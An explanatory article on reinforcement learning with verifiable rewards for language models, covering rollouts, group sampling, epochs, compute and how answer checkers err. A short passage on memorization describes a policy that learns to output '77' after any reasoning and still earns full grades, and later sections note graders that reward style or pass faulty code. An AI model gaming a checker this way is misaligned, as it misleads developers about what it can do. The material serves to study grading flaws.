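# Reinforcement learning on verifiable outcomes for language models: rollouts, outcome grading and repeated passes over the same prompts

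## Two ways to train a language model on a problem with a known answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose results a program can check, such as sums with a known total or computer functions that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts each problem several times, the program grades each attempt, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the successful attempts more likely. Developers use RLVR late in a model's training, usually in combination with an older method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce answers that a person or another model has written. Both methods can use the same list of problems, but SFT usually goes through it only once or twice, while RLVR may make up to hundreds or thousands of passes, according to a current textbook.

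### The model as a policy

A language model works on text in chunks called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce an answer, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until a token comes up that marks the end. Because every step is a draw, the same prompt (the question or task) can lead to many different completions (the whole text that the model writes in answer, reasoning included). As the RLHF Book's *Definitions* appendix sets out, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a completion *y* to a prompt *x* this gives

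$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the parameters, *y*ₜ for the token at position *t*, and *T* for the number of tokens. The symbol π comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model the policy is this distribution over completions. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, makes it simpler still: the policy is the model that one wants to train.

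The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any single long text is improbable. If the policy gives each of the sixty tokens in a worked solution a probability of 0.95, the solution has a probability of less than 5%. Many other wordings reach the same answer, and together they may account for most of what the policy writes.

### One prompt, trained on twice

Nathan Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on training models after their initial phase, illustrates automatic grading with the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The answer is 77. The same question works equally well for comparing the two methods.

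SFT needs a written solution. A suitable one lists the eight primes, keeps a running total (2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10, and so on up to 58 + 19 = 77) and puts the result in a box. The training software places this text after the prompt and reads off, position by position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is the negative sum of the logarithms of those probabilities:

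$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

A token the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.05 adds 3.0. Prompt tokens influence the predictions but add no loss, as the RLHF Book's *Course Prereqs* page explains. The loss is calculated the same way for wording as for arithmetic. If the solution continues with "Adding them" where the model gives most of the probability to "Their sum is", that harmless difference in phrasing may add more to the loss than the step 41 + 17 = 58, and training still corrects it.

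RLVR needs no solution, only the number 77 and a program that compares answers with it, the checker. The software samples a group of completions from the current policy, say eight. Three end in 77. One ends in 78 because it counts 1 as a prime, another in 75 because it leaves out 2, and the other three go wrong elsewhere. The checker extracts the boxed number from each completion and returns a grade, 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. An update then shifts probability towards the three successes. When the prompt comes round again, the software samples eight new completions from the altered policy. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes the same cycle of sampling, grading and updating, which continues over successive passes through a customer's prompts. The quantity to maximize is the expected grade:

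$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right]$$

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the grade, and 𝔼 is the average over all completions the policy could generate, each weighted by its probability. With grades of 0 and 1, this average equals the pass rate, the probability that one sampled completion is correct. Three successes in eight attempts give a rough estimate of 37.5%. On a full training set, each method averages its own quantity over the prompts.

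The two formulas have different optima. On this one prompt, the SFT loss falls to zero only when the policy puts all its probability on the single written solution. The expected grade reaches its maximum of 1 whenever every completion ends in 77, however the policy divides its probability among them. A completion that pairs the numbers off (3 + 17, 7 + 13, 11 + 19, then 2 and 5) earns the same grade as one that adds them in order. However, RLVR depends on early luck. If all eight attempts fail, it has no success to reinforce, while SFT can still train even a weak model to imitate the written solution.

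### Where the method and its name come from

Lambert calls updating a system according to whether its answer is correct "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning". An early application to language models was the self-taught reasoner, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which had a model write out its reasoning, kept the completions that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the procedure. The approach became famous on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI presented o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI attributed this behaviour to large-scale reinforcement learning in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and called the training process "highly data-efficient".

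The name came two months later, when Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the term RLVR in *Tülu 3*, their report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They used it for a training stage that adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second neural network, the reward model, is trained on people's preferences and then scores completions. The Tülu 3 team replaced the reward model with a fixed checking function. A verified answer earned 10 points and anything else earned 0, with a deduction for drifting too far from the starting model.

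Lambert recalls that the team's first choice of name was reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, or RLGT. "Ground truth" suits the question about primes, which has one true answer to compare against. It suits code less well, because a function that computes Fibonacci numbers can be written in many ways, and tests can confirm any of them without a reference solution. Instructions about the form of a text, which the Tülu 3 team also trained on, can likewise be met in many ways and checked without a reference text, so "verifiable" covers all three kinds of task.

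In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with a detailed account of the training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, for which the company skipped SFT and graded only the correctness of the final answer and the layout of the completion. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run. Lambert counts o1 and R1 as the first models to use this type of training successfully, and says the rest of the industry soon made it a priority.

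### Epochs, overfitting and memorization

An epoch is one full pass over the training prompts or examples. GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems that appears in both *STaR* and *Tülu 3*, has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, so one epoch covers 7,473 problems. A second epoch of SFT repeats the same solutions token for token, whereas a second epoch of RLVR repeats only the questions, and the policy, which has changed since the first, generates new completions.

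Training repeatedly on the same problems can cause overfitting, where results on those problems keep improving while results on new problems stall or get worse. Developers check for this by keeping some problems out of training, such as GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Zelikman and colleagues also went back to the original model in every round and trained it on the newly collected solutions, because they expected that continuing to train the same model from round to round would make it overfit.

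In the narrower case of memorization, a model may reproduce the written solution to the primes question word for word after enough passes over it. This may be harmless, since the model may handle new problems as well as before, but it can also take the place of learning to add up primes. RLVR doesn't guarantee against memorization either. A policy could learn to write "77" for this question after any reasoning, and the checker would return a 1 each time. A similar question would reveal this, because having memorized 77 doesn't help the model find that the primes less than 30 add up to 129.

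### The claim about repeated passes

Lambert's chapter contrasts RLVR with instruction tuning, which is SFT on instructions paired with good replies. Instruction tuning takes one or two epochs, while RLVR, he writes, can involve "hundreds or thousands of epochs over the same few data points". He explains that the model needs time to learn new behaviours, and that behaviours that seldom work in the starting model become robust during training.

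Nearly the same sentence appears in *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses*, a December 2024 post in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. The post discussed a new OpenAI service that let customers apply reinforcement learning to their own problems. OpenAI had said that "dozens" of examples would be enough, which largely explains the size of Lambert's figure. With fifty prompts, 10,000 visits amount to 200 epochs, compared with fewer than one and a half on GSM8K.

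The runs Lambert could cite at the time made fewer passes over their prompts than the book says are possible. The post describes hundreds of thousands of rollouts (completions sampled for training) on datasets of a few thousand prompts, "without overfitting", which is something like a hundred rollouts per prompt. *Tülu 3*, by Lambert and colleagues, gives firmer figures for its trial runs, with about 100,000 rollouts on 7,473 problems, or 13 epochs. The final run of the 70-billion-parameter model was set to use 400,000 rollouts on roughly 30,000 prompts, which is also about 13 epochs, and for the released models they chose a version saved before the end of the run. These runs don't contradict the book, which says only that RLVR "can" involve so many passes, but the upper end of the range needs evidence from elsewhere.

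The Tülu 3 team chose two epochs for SFT after trying different numbers on an earlier collection of examples. To their surprise, training for longer brought no further improvement. This is a good reason to stop at two, but it does not show that a third or fourth pass would have made the model worse.

The number of attempts per question in an epoch also varies between runs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 1.6 epochs with 16 completions per question per epoch, which amounts to about 26 attempts per question. The Tülu 3 trials ran for 13 epochs with one completion per question per epoch, so R1-Zero made about twice as many attempts per question in far fewer epochs.

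Lambert's sentence contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that RLVR tolerates more repetition than SFT, so extra passes over the same problems do less harm. The second is that RLVR needs more repetition, so a developer who stopped after two passes would lose most of the benefit. Researchers can test tolerance by adding passes over a fixed set of training problems under both methods and measuring performance on held-out problems. The answer matters most to developers who have few checkable problems and cannot easily get more.

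To test whether RLVR needs repeated prompts, an experiment would hold the number of rollouts fixed and vary the number of distinct prompts. If ten prompts with a thousand visits each produce no better a model than a thousand prompts with ten visits each, then RLVR can tolerate repetition but does not require it. R1-Zero's large gain in 1.6 epochs is evidence that RLVR does not need repetition, at least where prompts are plentiful. It does not show whether more repetition would hurt the results, because DeepSeek reused the questions too few times in that run.

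## Rollouts: sampling many completions for one prompt

The software sampled eight completions for the question about primes and graded each one. Each completion is a rollout, which in reinforcement learning means a single run of a policy from start to finish. In tasks with tools, a rollout includes every search or command the model issues and every result it gets back. The rollouts for one prompt in one training step form a group, and the number of rollouts in the group is the group size, *G*. A batch is all the rollouts in a training step, so 32 prompts with a group size of 16 make a batch of 512 rollouts.

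A correct completion is worth making more likely if the model usually fails the question, but there is little to learn from it if the model always succeeds. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, therefore weights each rollout by its advantage, which depends on how far its grade is above or below the group's average. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every grade equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

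### Sampling temperature

A group can contain both correct and incorrect completions only if its completions differ, and the sampling temperature controls how much they do. Before drawing each token, the software raises every token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature approaches 0, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, and the completions in a group become identical.

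Training runs commonly sample at a temperature of 1, which draws rollouts from the policy itself rather than a sharper or flatter version of it. The share of correct answers in a group is therefore a fair estimate of the policy's pass rate on that prompt.

### The chance of a mixed group

Let *p* be the pass rate on a prompt. The attempts are independent draws, so all *G* of them are right with probability *p*^*G* and all are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. The remaining probability belongs to mixed groups:

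$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With 16 attempts at a pass rate of 0.01, the probability that all of them fail is 0.99^16, or 85%. The chance that all of them succeed is negligible, so the chance of a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers, is about 15%. At a pass rate of 0.5, a mixed group is almost certain. At 0.9, the chance is 81%, because all 16 attempts succeed with probability 0.9^16, or about 0.19.

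| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Larger groups help most when the pass rate is close to 0 or 1. Going from 16 attempts to 64 quadruples the sampling compute. This triples the chance of getting both correct and incorrect attempts in a group when the pass rate is 0.01, but adds practically nothing when it is 0.5.

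A related measure, pass@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* completions is right. For a single prompt it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A policy with a pass rate of 0.01 has a pass@16 of 15% and a pass@100 of 63%, and it needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. A hard prompt that produces no correct completion on one visit may produce one on a later visit, even if the policy doesn't improve in the meantime. At the same pass rate, ten visits with 16 attempts each give an 80% chance of at least one success.

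The formula doesn't work on the average pass rate of a whole test. If a model never solves half the problems and solves each of the others 2% of the time, its average pass rate is 1%. Its pass@100 over the whole test is 43%, but applying the formula to the average gives 63%.

### Dropping prompts that are too easy or too hard

Since prompts near either extreme rarely produce mixed groups, developers often filter prompts by difficulty before training.

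The method in *PVPO* (2025) starts with rollouts from a fixed reference model, drops the prompts this model always solves and keeps those it sometimes solves. The prompts it never solves go to a larger model, and if that model finds the answer, its solution later replaces one rollout in the group. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved each mathematics problem and trained on the easiest problems first.

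A filter applied only once goes out of date as the policy improves. The supplement to DeepSeek-AI's *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reports R1-Zero's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 0.55 to 0.90 during training, while the three easiest levels soon reached 0.90 to 0.95. If the pass rate on a single prompt rises from 0.55 to 0.95, the chance that 16 attempts form a mixed group falls from almost 100% to 56%.

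In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved the filter into the training loop and called it dynamic sampling. At each step, they sample a group of completions for every prompt in a batch, discard the groups with uniform grades, and draw more prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed grades. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model, adding their improvements to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling raised the score on the 2024 AIME competition from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain. Because it was added last, those eight points measure its effect on top of the other changes, and it might add more or less on its own.

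The extra sampling can be expensive. At a pass rate of 0.01, the software has to generate an average of about 108 rollouts for each mixed group of 16. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the cost of a different version, which stays with one prompt until it has both a right and a wrong completion. The expected number of attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

which gives 3 at a pass rate of 0.5, about 10 at 0.1 and about 100 at 0.01. The paper also warns that published step counts usually include only the steps that update the model, while the number of sampling steps may be five times as high. Yu and colleagues nevertheless found that total training time hardly changed, because their model needed fewer updates and the longest completions determined how long each round took anyway.

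*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, found that the filter required more computation without guaranteeing better results. The paper's explanation is less convincing than its argument about computation, because in its example the filter removes the right completions for a prompt and leaves the wrong ones, whereas the rule in *DAPO* keeps or discards whole groups of completions.

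*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that dynamic sampling, though it improves accuracy, makes learning from hard prompts inefficient. At a pass rate of 0.01, a right completion is almost always in a mixed group, one with both right and wrong completions, but a wrong completion is in one only about 14% of the time. Discarding all other groups therefore leaves the average advantage of a right completion almost unchanged and makes that of a wrong one about seven times as large. According to the paper, the model then learns mainly to avoid the wrong answers it has produced, and less to repeat the rare right ones. However, the positive and negative advantages within each mixed group cancel out with or without the filter.

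### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's settings

DeepSeek's supplement gives its most detailed settings for DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, a smaller model than R1-Zero. Each sampling round produces 16 completions for each of 512 questions, or 8,192 in total. The software randomly splits these into 16 mini-batches of 512 completions and makes one update with each mini-batch, so it uses each completion only once.

For the full R1-Zero, the supplement's charts cover about 10,000 steps. If each step also took 32 questions, the run used about 320,000 questions, counting repeats, and 1.6 epochs would imply about 200,000 different questions. The supplement's data table lists only 80,000, with 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. Another 66,000 general prompts were used to make the later R1 more helpful and less harmful.

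With only 80,000 questions, the same number of visits would mean four epochs and 64 attempts per question, rather than 1.6 epochs and 26 attempts. R1-Zero may have trained on more questions than the table describes, or the full run may have used a different number of questions per step. Both epoch counts are far below the hundreds of passes that Lambert describes.

### What rollouts cost and why they go stale

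Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. This cost $202,000 at the rental price of $2 per GPU-hour assumed in the supplement. If each of the roughly 10,000 steps used 512 completions, each completion took about 70 seconds of GPU time on average, including its share of the time spent on updates.

Generation is slow because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. An update can process all the tokens of a finished completion in parallel. The longest completions cause the most delay, as a cost model in *DARTS* (2026) makes clear. With *M* completions in order of length, from *l*₁ to *l*_*M*, and *l*₀ = 0, the duration of a round is

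$$T_{\text{rollout}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} (l_m - l_{m-1}) \cdot \text{PTL}(M - m + 1)$$

where PTL(*b*) is the time per token while *b* completions are still running. Suppose that 15 completions stop after 2,000 tokens and one continues to 16,000. For the last 14,000 tokens, the hardware works on a single completion. Each token takes less time when fewer completions are running, but most of the round may still go to that one straggler.

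Developers therefore prefer to generate many rollouts together and keep the hardware busy while the model updates. Both practices make rollouts slightly stale, meaning an older version of the policy generated them. In the DeepSeek settings, the first mini-batch of a round comes from the current policy, but the model has been updated 15 times before it trains on the sixteenth. Yu and colleagues also made 16 updates per round. This training is only approximately on-policy, and the update rule has to account for the difference between the policy that generated the rollouts and the one being updated.

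Some systems generate completions and update the model on separate machines. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used 64 of the 80 GPUs in its runs to generate completions. If the generators waited for every update, most of the hardware would sit idle, so such a system can let them continue with slightly old parameters. IQuest Research, the developer of an open model for command-line work, limits the resulting delay in a related training stage, where a student model learns from stronger teachers' assessments of its own rollouts. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a system that regularly sends the student's latest parameters to the generators and controls how old a rollout may be.

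### Rollouts with tools

When a model uses tools, a rollout alternates between the model's text and the tools' responses, such as search results or the output of a program. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models to plan trips and allowed up to 60 tool calls per rollout. Training used 1,000 prompts and sampled eight rollouts per prompt in each of five epochs, for a total of 40 attempts at each prompt.

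These rollouts can take much more compute than answers to mathematics questions. *Glasseek* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter search model for 100 steps, with 16 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. The 12,800 rollouts and their updates took about 1,536 GPU-hours, or roughly seven GPU-minutes per rollout. That is about six times the estimate for R1-Zero, a far larger model, although differences in hardware make the comparison rough. The three epochs of SFT before RL took 240 GPU-hours.

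Tools also introduce failures unrelated to the policy, such as a website being down or a test environment crashing. If such a failure counts as a wrong answer, a group's results may look mixed even though the model did equally well in every rollout. IQuest Research's training design excludes faults in the environment from the update. It also compares rollouts only if they used the same version of the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, so that an improvement in the harness isn't mistaken for a better attempt.

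Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward are as useless in search tasks as in mathematics, and *DSPO* (2025) keeps only groups that mix successes and failures. In tasks with many turns, new attempts can also start partway through an earlier rollout. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes TRACE, which divides a fixed budget between starting from the prompt and branching from earlier rollouts, to get more contrast between good and bad continuations.

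### More prompts or more attempts per prompt

*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) breaks the total number of rollouts, *C*, into three factors:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

Here *B*ₚ is the number of prompts per step, *n* the group size and *M* the number of updates. With a fixed budget, doubling the group size means halving the number of prompts per step or the number of updates. Developers divide their budgets quite differently:

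| Run | Task | Prompts sampled together | Rollouts per prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 512 | 16 | 8,192 |
| *DAPO* | Mathematics | 512 | 16 | 8,192 |
| *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* | Mathematics, code | 48 | 16 | 768 |
| *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* | Trip planning with tools | 32 | 8 | 256 |
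| *Glasseek* | Search | 16 | 8 | 128 |

Search tasks can also use large batches. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) sampled 256 prompts per step with five rollouts each. Over 500 steps this produced 640,000 rollouts, but the training set held 170,000 prompts, so the run covered only 0.75 epochs and never returned to a prompt.

Two analyses from 2026 favour more prompts over more rollouts per prompt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared one rollout per prompt with eight rollouts per prompt on an eighth as many prompts, keeping the total number of rollouts the same. Using eight per prompt gave noisier updates because fewer prompts represented the training set. The comparison did not measure the final model's accuracy, and it did not count the eight extra rollouts per prompt that the researchers had generated beforehand to establish each prompt's average grade.

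*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, provided that every rollout takes the same amount of compute. In practice, the model processes a new prompt once and reuses that work for further rollouts. The best number of rollouts per prompt then grows with the two-thirds power of the ratio of reading compute to writing compute, so doubling that ratio raises the best number by about 60%. DeepSeek's mathematics prompts average 122 tokens, so reading them takes little compute compared with writing thousands of tokens of reasoning. A long document in the prompt would favour more rollouts.

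GRPO cannot take this advice as far as a group of one, because the grade would equal the average and the advantage would always be zero. Several methods therefore keep groups but vary their size. Pilot-Commit, from *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), makes a few trial attempts at each prompt to estimate its pass rate, then uses the rest of the rollout budget on prompts whose grades vary most. For grades of 0 and 1, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 0.01 at a pass rate of 0.01. The method still allocates attempts to hard prompts with occasional successes, because their variance will grow as the policy improves, while that of nearly solved prompts will shrink.

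*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) presents a method that samples completions in stages and stops once one is correct. If every attempt fails, the method replaces one with a correct completion from an earlier visit to the same prompt, when one is available. Repeated visits thus help with prompts that the current policy fails, but the reused completion comes from an older policy.

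Standard GRPO gives every prompt the same number of rollouts in every epoch. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) instead lets the number vary by prompt and by epoch within the same total for the whole run, so a useful prompt can receive more attempts over several visits. Its theory treats each prompt's value for learning as fixed, although in an actual run that value changes with the pass rate.

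## Outcome grading: what a checker measures and what it misses

An outcome is verifiable if a program can decide, from a finished rollout, whether it meets a condition the developer fixed in advance. For the question about primes, the condition is that the number in the box equals 77. The developer wants a model that can find primes and add them, and the condition is a proxy for that ability. A grade can therefore mislead if the program checks the condition incorrectly or if the condition is a poor proxy.

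### Kinds of checker

Mathematics answers are usually graded by answer matching. A program extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. Lambert notes that a simple search pattern can extract a number from a box around the final answer, and that a fixed phrase such as "The answer is:" can mark the answer equally well. The program may compare the answers literally, numerically within a tolerance, or symbolically, using algebra software that recognizes *x*(*x* + 1) and *x*² + *x* as equal.

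Developers mostly grade code with unit tests, which run the model's program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with known values. In Lambert's example, a function for the *n*th Fibonacci number must return 0 for *n* = 0, 1 for *n* = 1 and 55 for *n* = 10.

In formal mathematics, the model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small trusted program called the kernel verifies every step. This leaves very little doubt about the proof, but the kernel doesn't check whether the Lean statement matches the original problem as written in words. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof of the wrong statement still earns a 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty grading, including an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings. Some statements in those benchmarks were empty, and others had no proof.

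Code can also test the form of a text. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, give the example of a prompt for a text that mentions Paris, avoids the word "travel" and has three bullet points, no more and no fewer. A few lines of code can check all three requirements, but these checks don't measure whether the text is any good.

### Reward models, judges and step-by-step grading

The learned reward model in RLHF scores a whole completion without seeing a reference answer. A language-model judge compares the completion with a reference answer or a list of criteria and returns a verdict, often yes or no. The verdict looks like a checker's grade, but it comes from a network instead of rules a developer can read, so nobody can fully predict how the judge will respond to unusual text. Process grading scores individual reasoning steps, with or without the result, and usually relies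 on a trained model too.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared a checker with a reward model under the same training recipe. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 15 epochs on 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 such problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.8% with the checker and to 78.8% with the reward model, so the checker was only slightly better in this setting. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended conversation, training with the reward model on chat prompts gave a win rate of 61.2%, against 29.9% for training with the checker on mathematics problems. Most of that gap came from the prompts, because training with the reward model on the mathematics problems gave only 34.3%.

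### All or nothing, or partial credit

A program that passes nine tests out of ten can earn a grade of 0 or 0.9. Lambert describes both practices: a gate that gives 1 only if every test passes, and partial credit in proportion to the number passed. Dash and colleagues write the two grades for a task with *K* requirements as

$$S = \prod_{k=1}^{K} Y_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar{S} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Y_k$$

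where *Y*ₖ is 1 if the completion meets requirement *k* and 0 otherwise. A text with three bullet points that mentions Paris but also uses the word "travel" gets 0 under the strict rule and 2/3 under partial credit.

Partial credit helps most on hard prompts. If each of the eight programs in a group fails at least one test, their strict grades are all 0, but their partial grades usually differ and can still guide the update. When a language model does the grading, averaging its judgements on the *K* requirements also reduces random error in the grade. If those judgements err independently, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4*K*), compared with up to 1/4 for a single verdict. Unit tests that always return the same result have no random error to reduce.

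The drawback of partial credit is that it rewards incomplete work. In a group without a complete solution, the answer that passes the most tests gets a positive advantage even if its approach can never pass the rest. Dash and colleagues prove that item-by-item grading brings the update closer to the ideal one for complete answers, as long as the grader recognizes a met requirement at least as reliably as it recognizes a complete answer. For incomplete answers, this holds only if the partial credit is small enough. In their experiments, checklist grades from a language model raised the score on IFEval, a public test of format constraints, by up to 11.1 points.

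### Four hard cases

A checker produces a false negative when it rejects a correct answer because it doesn't recognize the form, such as 12/36 where the reference is 1/3, or "180 minutes" for "3 hours". In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four checker configurations. The best accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the worst 53.8%, although Xin scored each one only on the forms it is meant to handle, so the inputs differed slightly. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half the answer pairs. In the library's default configuration, spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures, and difficult mathematics caused few.

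Xin also found a false positive, where the checker accepts a wrong answer. One configuration tolerates a relative difference of 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the true value was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the true value was 10,000 or more. The error rate of such a checker can therefore range from zero on a test with small numbers to very high on a test with large numbers.

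A right answer can also come from invalid reasoning. A completion might count 1 as a prime, make an addition error of one and still arrive at 77. Marking it correct is right if the developer only wanted the right number, but it is a false positive if the developer wanted valid reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi point out. The error rate therefore depends on what the grade is supposed to measure. Process grading addresses this problem, but the survey describes a case where 43% of the reward gained from a process grader vanished once the researchers rephrased the completions, because the grader had partly rewarded style.

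Incomplete tests cause false positives in code grading. A function that computes Fibonacci numbers from a formula with ordinary floating-point arithmetic passes all three of Lambert's tests, but rounding makes it wrong for values of *n* above about 70. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, and found that models' pass@*k* fell by up to 19% to 29%. Stricter tests can be wrong too. In another study in the survey, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were actually faulty.

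Finally, a grade of 0 may reflect a fault in the test environment or the checker rather than a wrong answer. One of Xin's configurations returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewrites. It accepted all of those, so its failures were all crashes or other processing errors, which a better comparison rule would not have fixed. The training design in *IQuest-Q1* leaves environment faults out of the update and discards any sample whose grader was at fault. The developers also check in advance that each task's reference solution passes and that a solution that does nothing fails.

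### How often mathematical checkers err

Published error rates are hard to compare because studies divide by different totals. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran three widely used rule-based checkers on completions from a strong reasoning model and treated GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth, after confirming that they agreed closely with human verdicts. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, compared a rule-based checker with a language-model judge on MATH500. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, re-examined 226,000 completions that a rule-based checker had rejected, and counted a rejection as mistaken only if two language models both judged the answer correct. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) audited a less common design, in which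 a language model wrote a separate checker for each theorem.

| Study | Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Rules | 14% of right answers | Under 1% of acceptances |
| Cai and colleagues | Rules | 10.4% of all problems | None |
| Cai and colleagues | Language model | 16.2% of all problems | 33.6% of all problems |
| Xu and colleagues | Rules | 38.5% of rejections | Not measured |
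| *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* | Program for each theorem | 2 of 76 rejections | 2 of 101 acceptances |

The rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers. The 38.5% is the share of rejected completions that were right, though both Cai and colleagues and Xin call it a false-negative rate. It looks worse than the other figures, but a checker that rejected only ten completions in a thousand, four of them right, would score 40% on this measure.

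The false-acceptance figure in the study by Huang and colleagues is also hard to interpret without the pass rate. Suppose 1% of acceptances are wrong and the checker accepts 86% of right answers. At a pass rate of 0.5, it then accepts about 0.9% of wrong answers. At a pass rate of 0.9, there are far fewer wrong answers, so the same figures mean it accepts about 8% of them.

Checkers reject correct answers more often as models improve and questions become more varied. On the hardest of the four datasets that Huang and colleagues used, the checkers rejected 22% of correct answers, and on general science questions one of them rejected more than half. An error rate measured before training may therefore be out of date by the end of training.

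### What random errors do to training

Let *a* be the false-positive rate, the probability that the checker accepts a wrong completion, and *b* the false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a right one. Suppose that both are constant, so that whether the checker errs depends only on whether the completion is right and otherwise on chance. A right completion then has an expected grade of 1 − *b* and a wrong one an expected grade of *a*. At a pass rate of *p*, the average over all completions is

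$$\mathbb{E}[\text{grade}] = p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises this average fastest. Since *a* and *b* don't depend on the parameters,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{grade}] = (1-a-b)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

When *a* + *b* is below 1, the gradient points in the same direction as with a perfect checker, but its length is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. This factor is 0.85 when *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.14, and 0.4 when both are 0.3. When *a* + *b* = 1, the checker accepts right and wrong completions equally often, so the grade carries no information. When the sum is above 1, the checker accepts wrong completions more often than right ones, and training lowers the pass rate.

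Subtracting the group's average grade doesn't change this. The expected advantage becomes (1 − *a* − *b*)(1 − *p*) for a right completion and −(1 − *a* − *b*)*p* for a wrong one. The separate term *a* disappears because it raises every grade equally. GRPO also divides by the spread of grades in the group, which rescales the advantage but doesn't change its sign.

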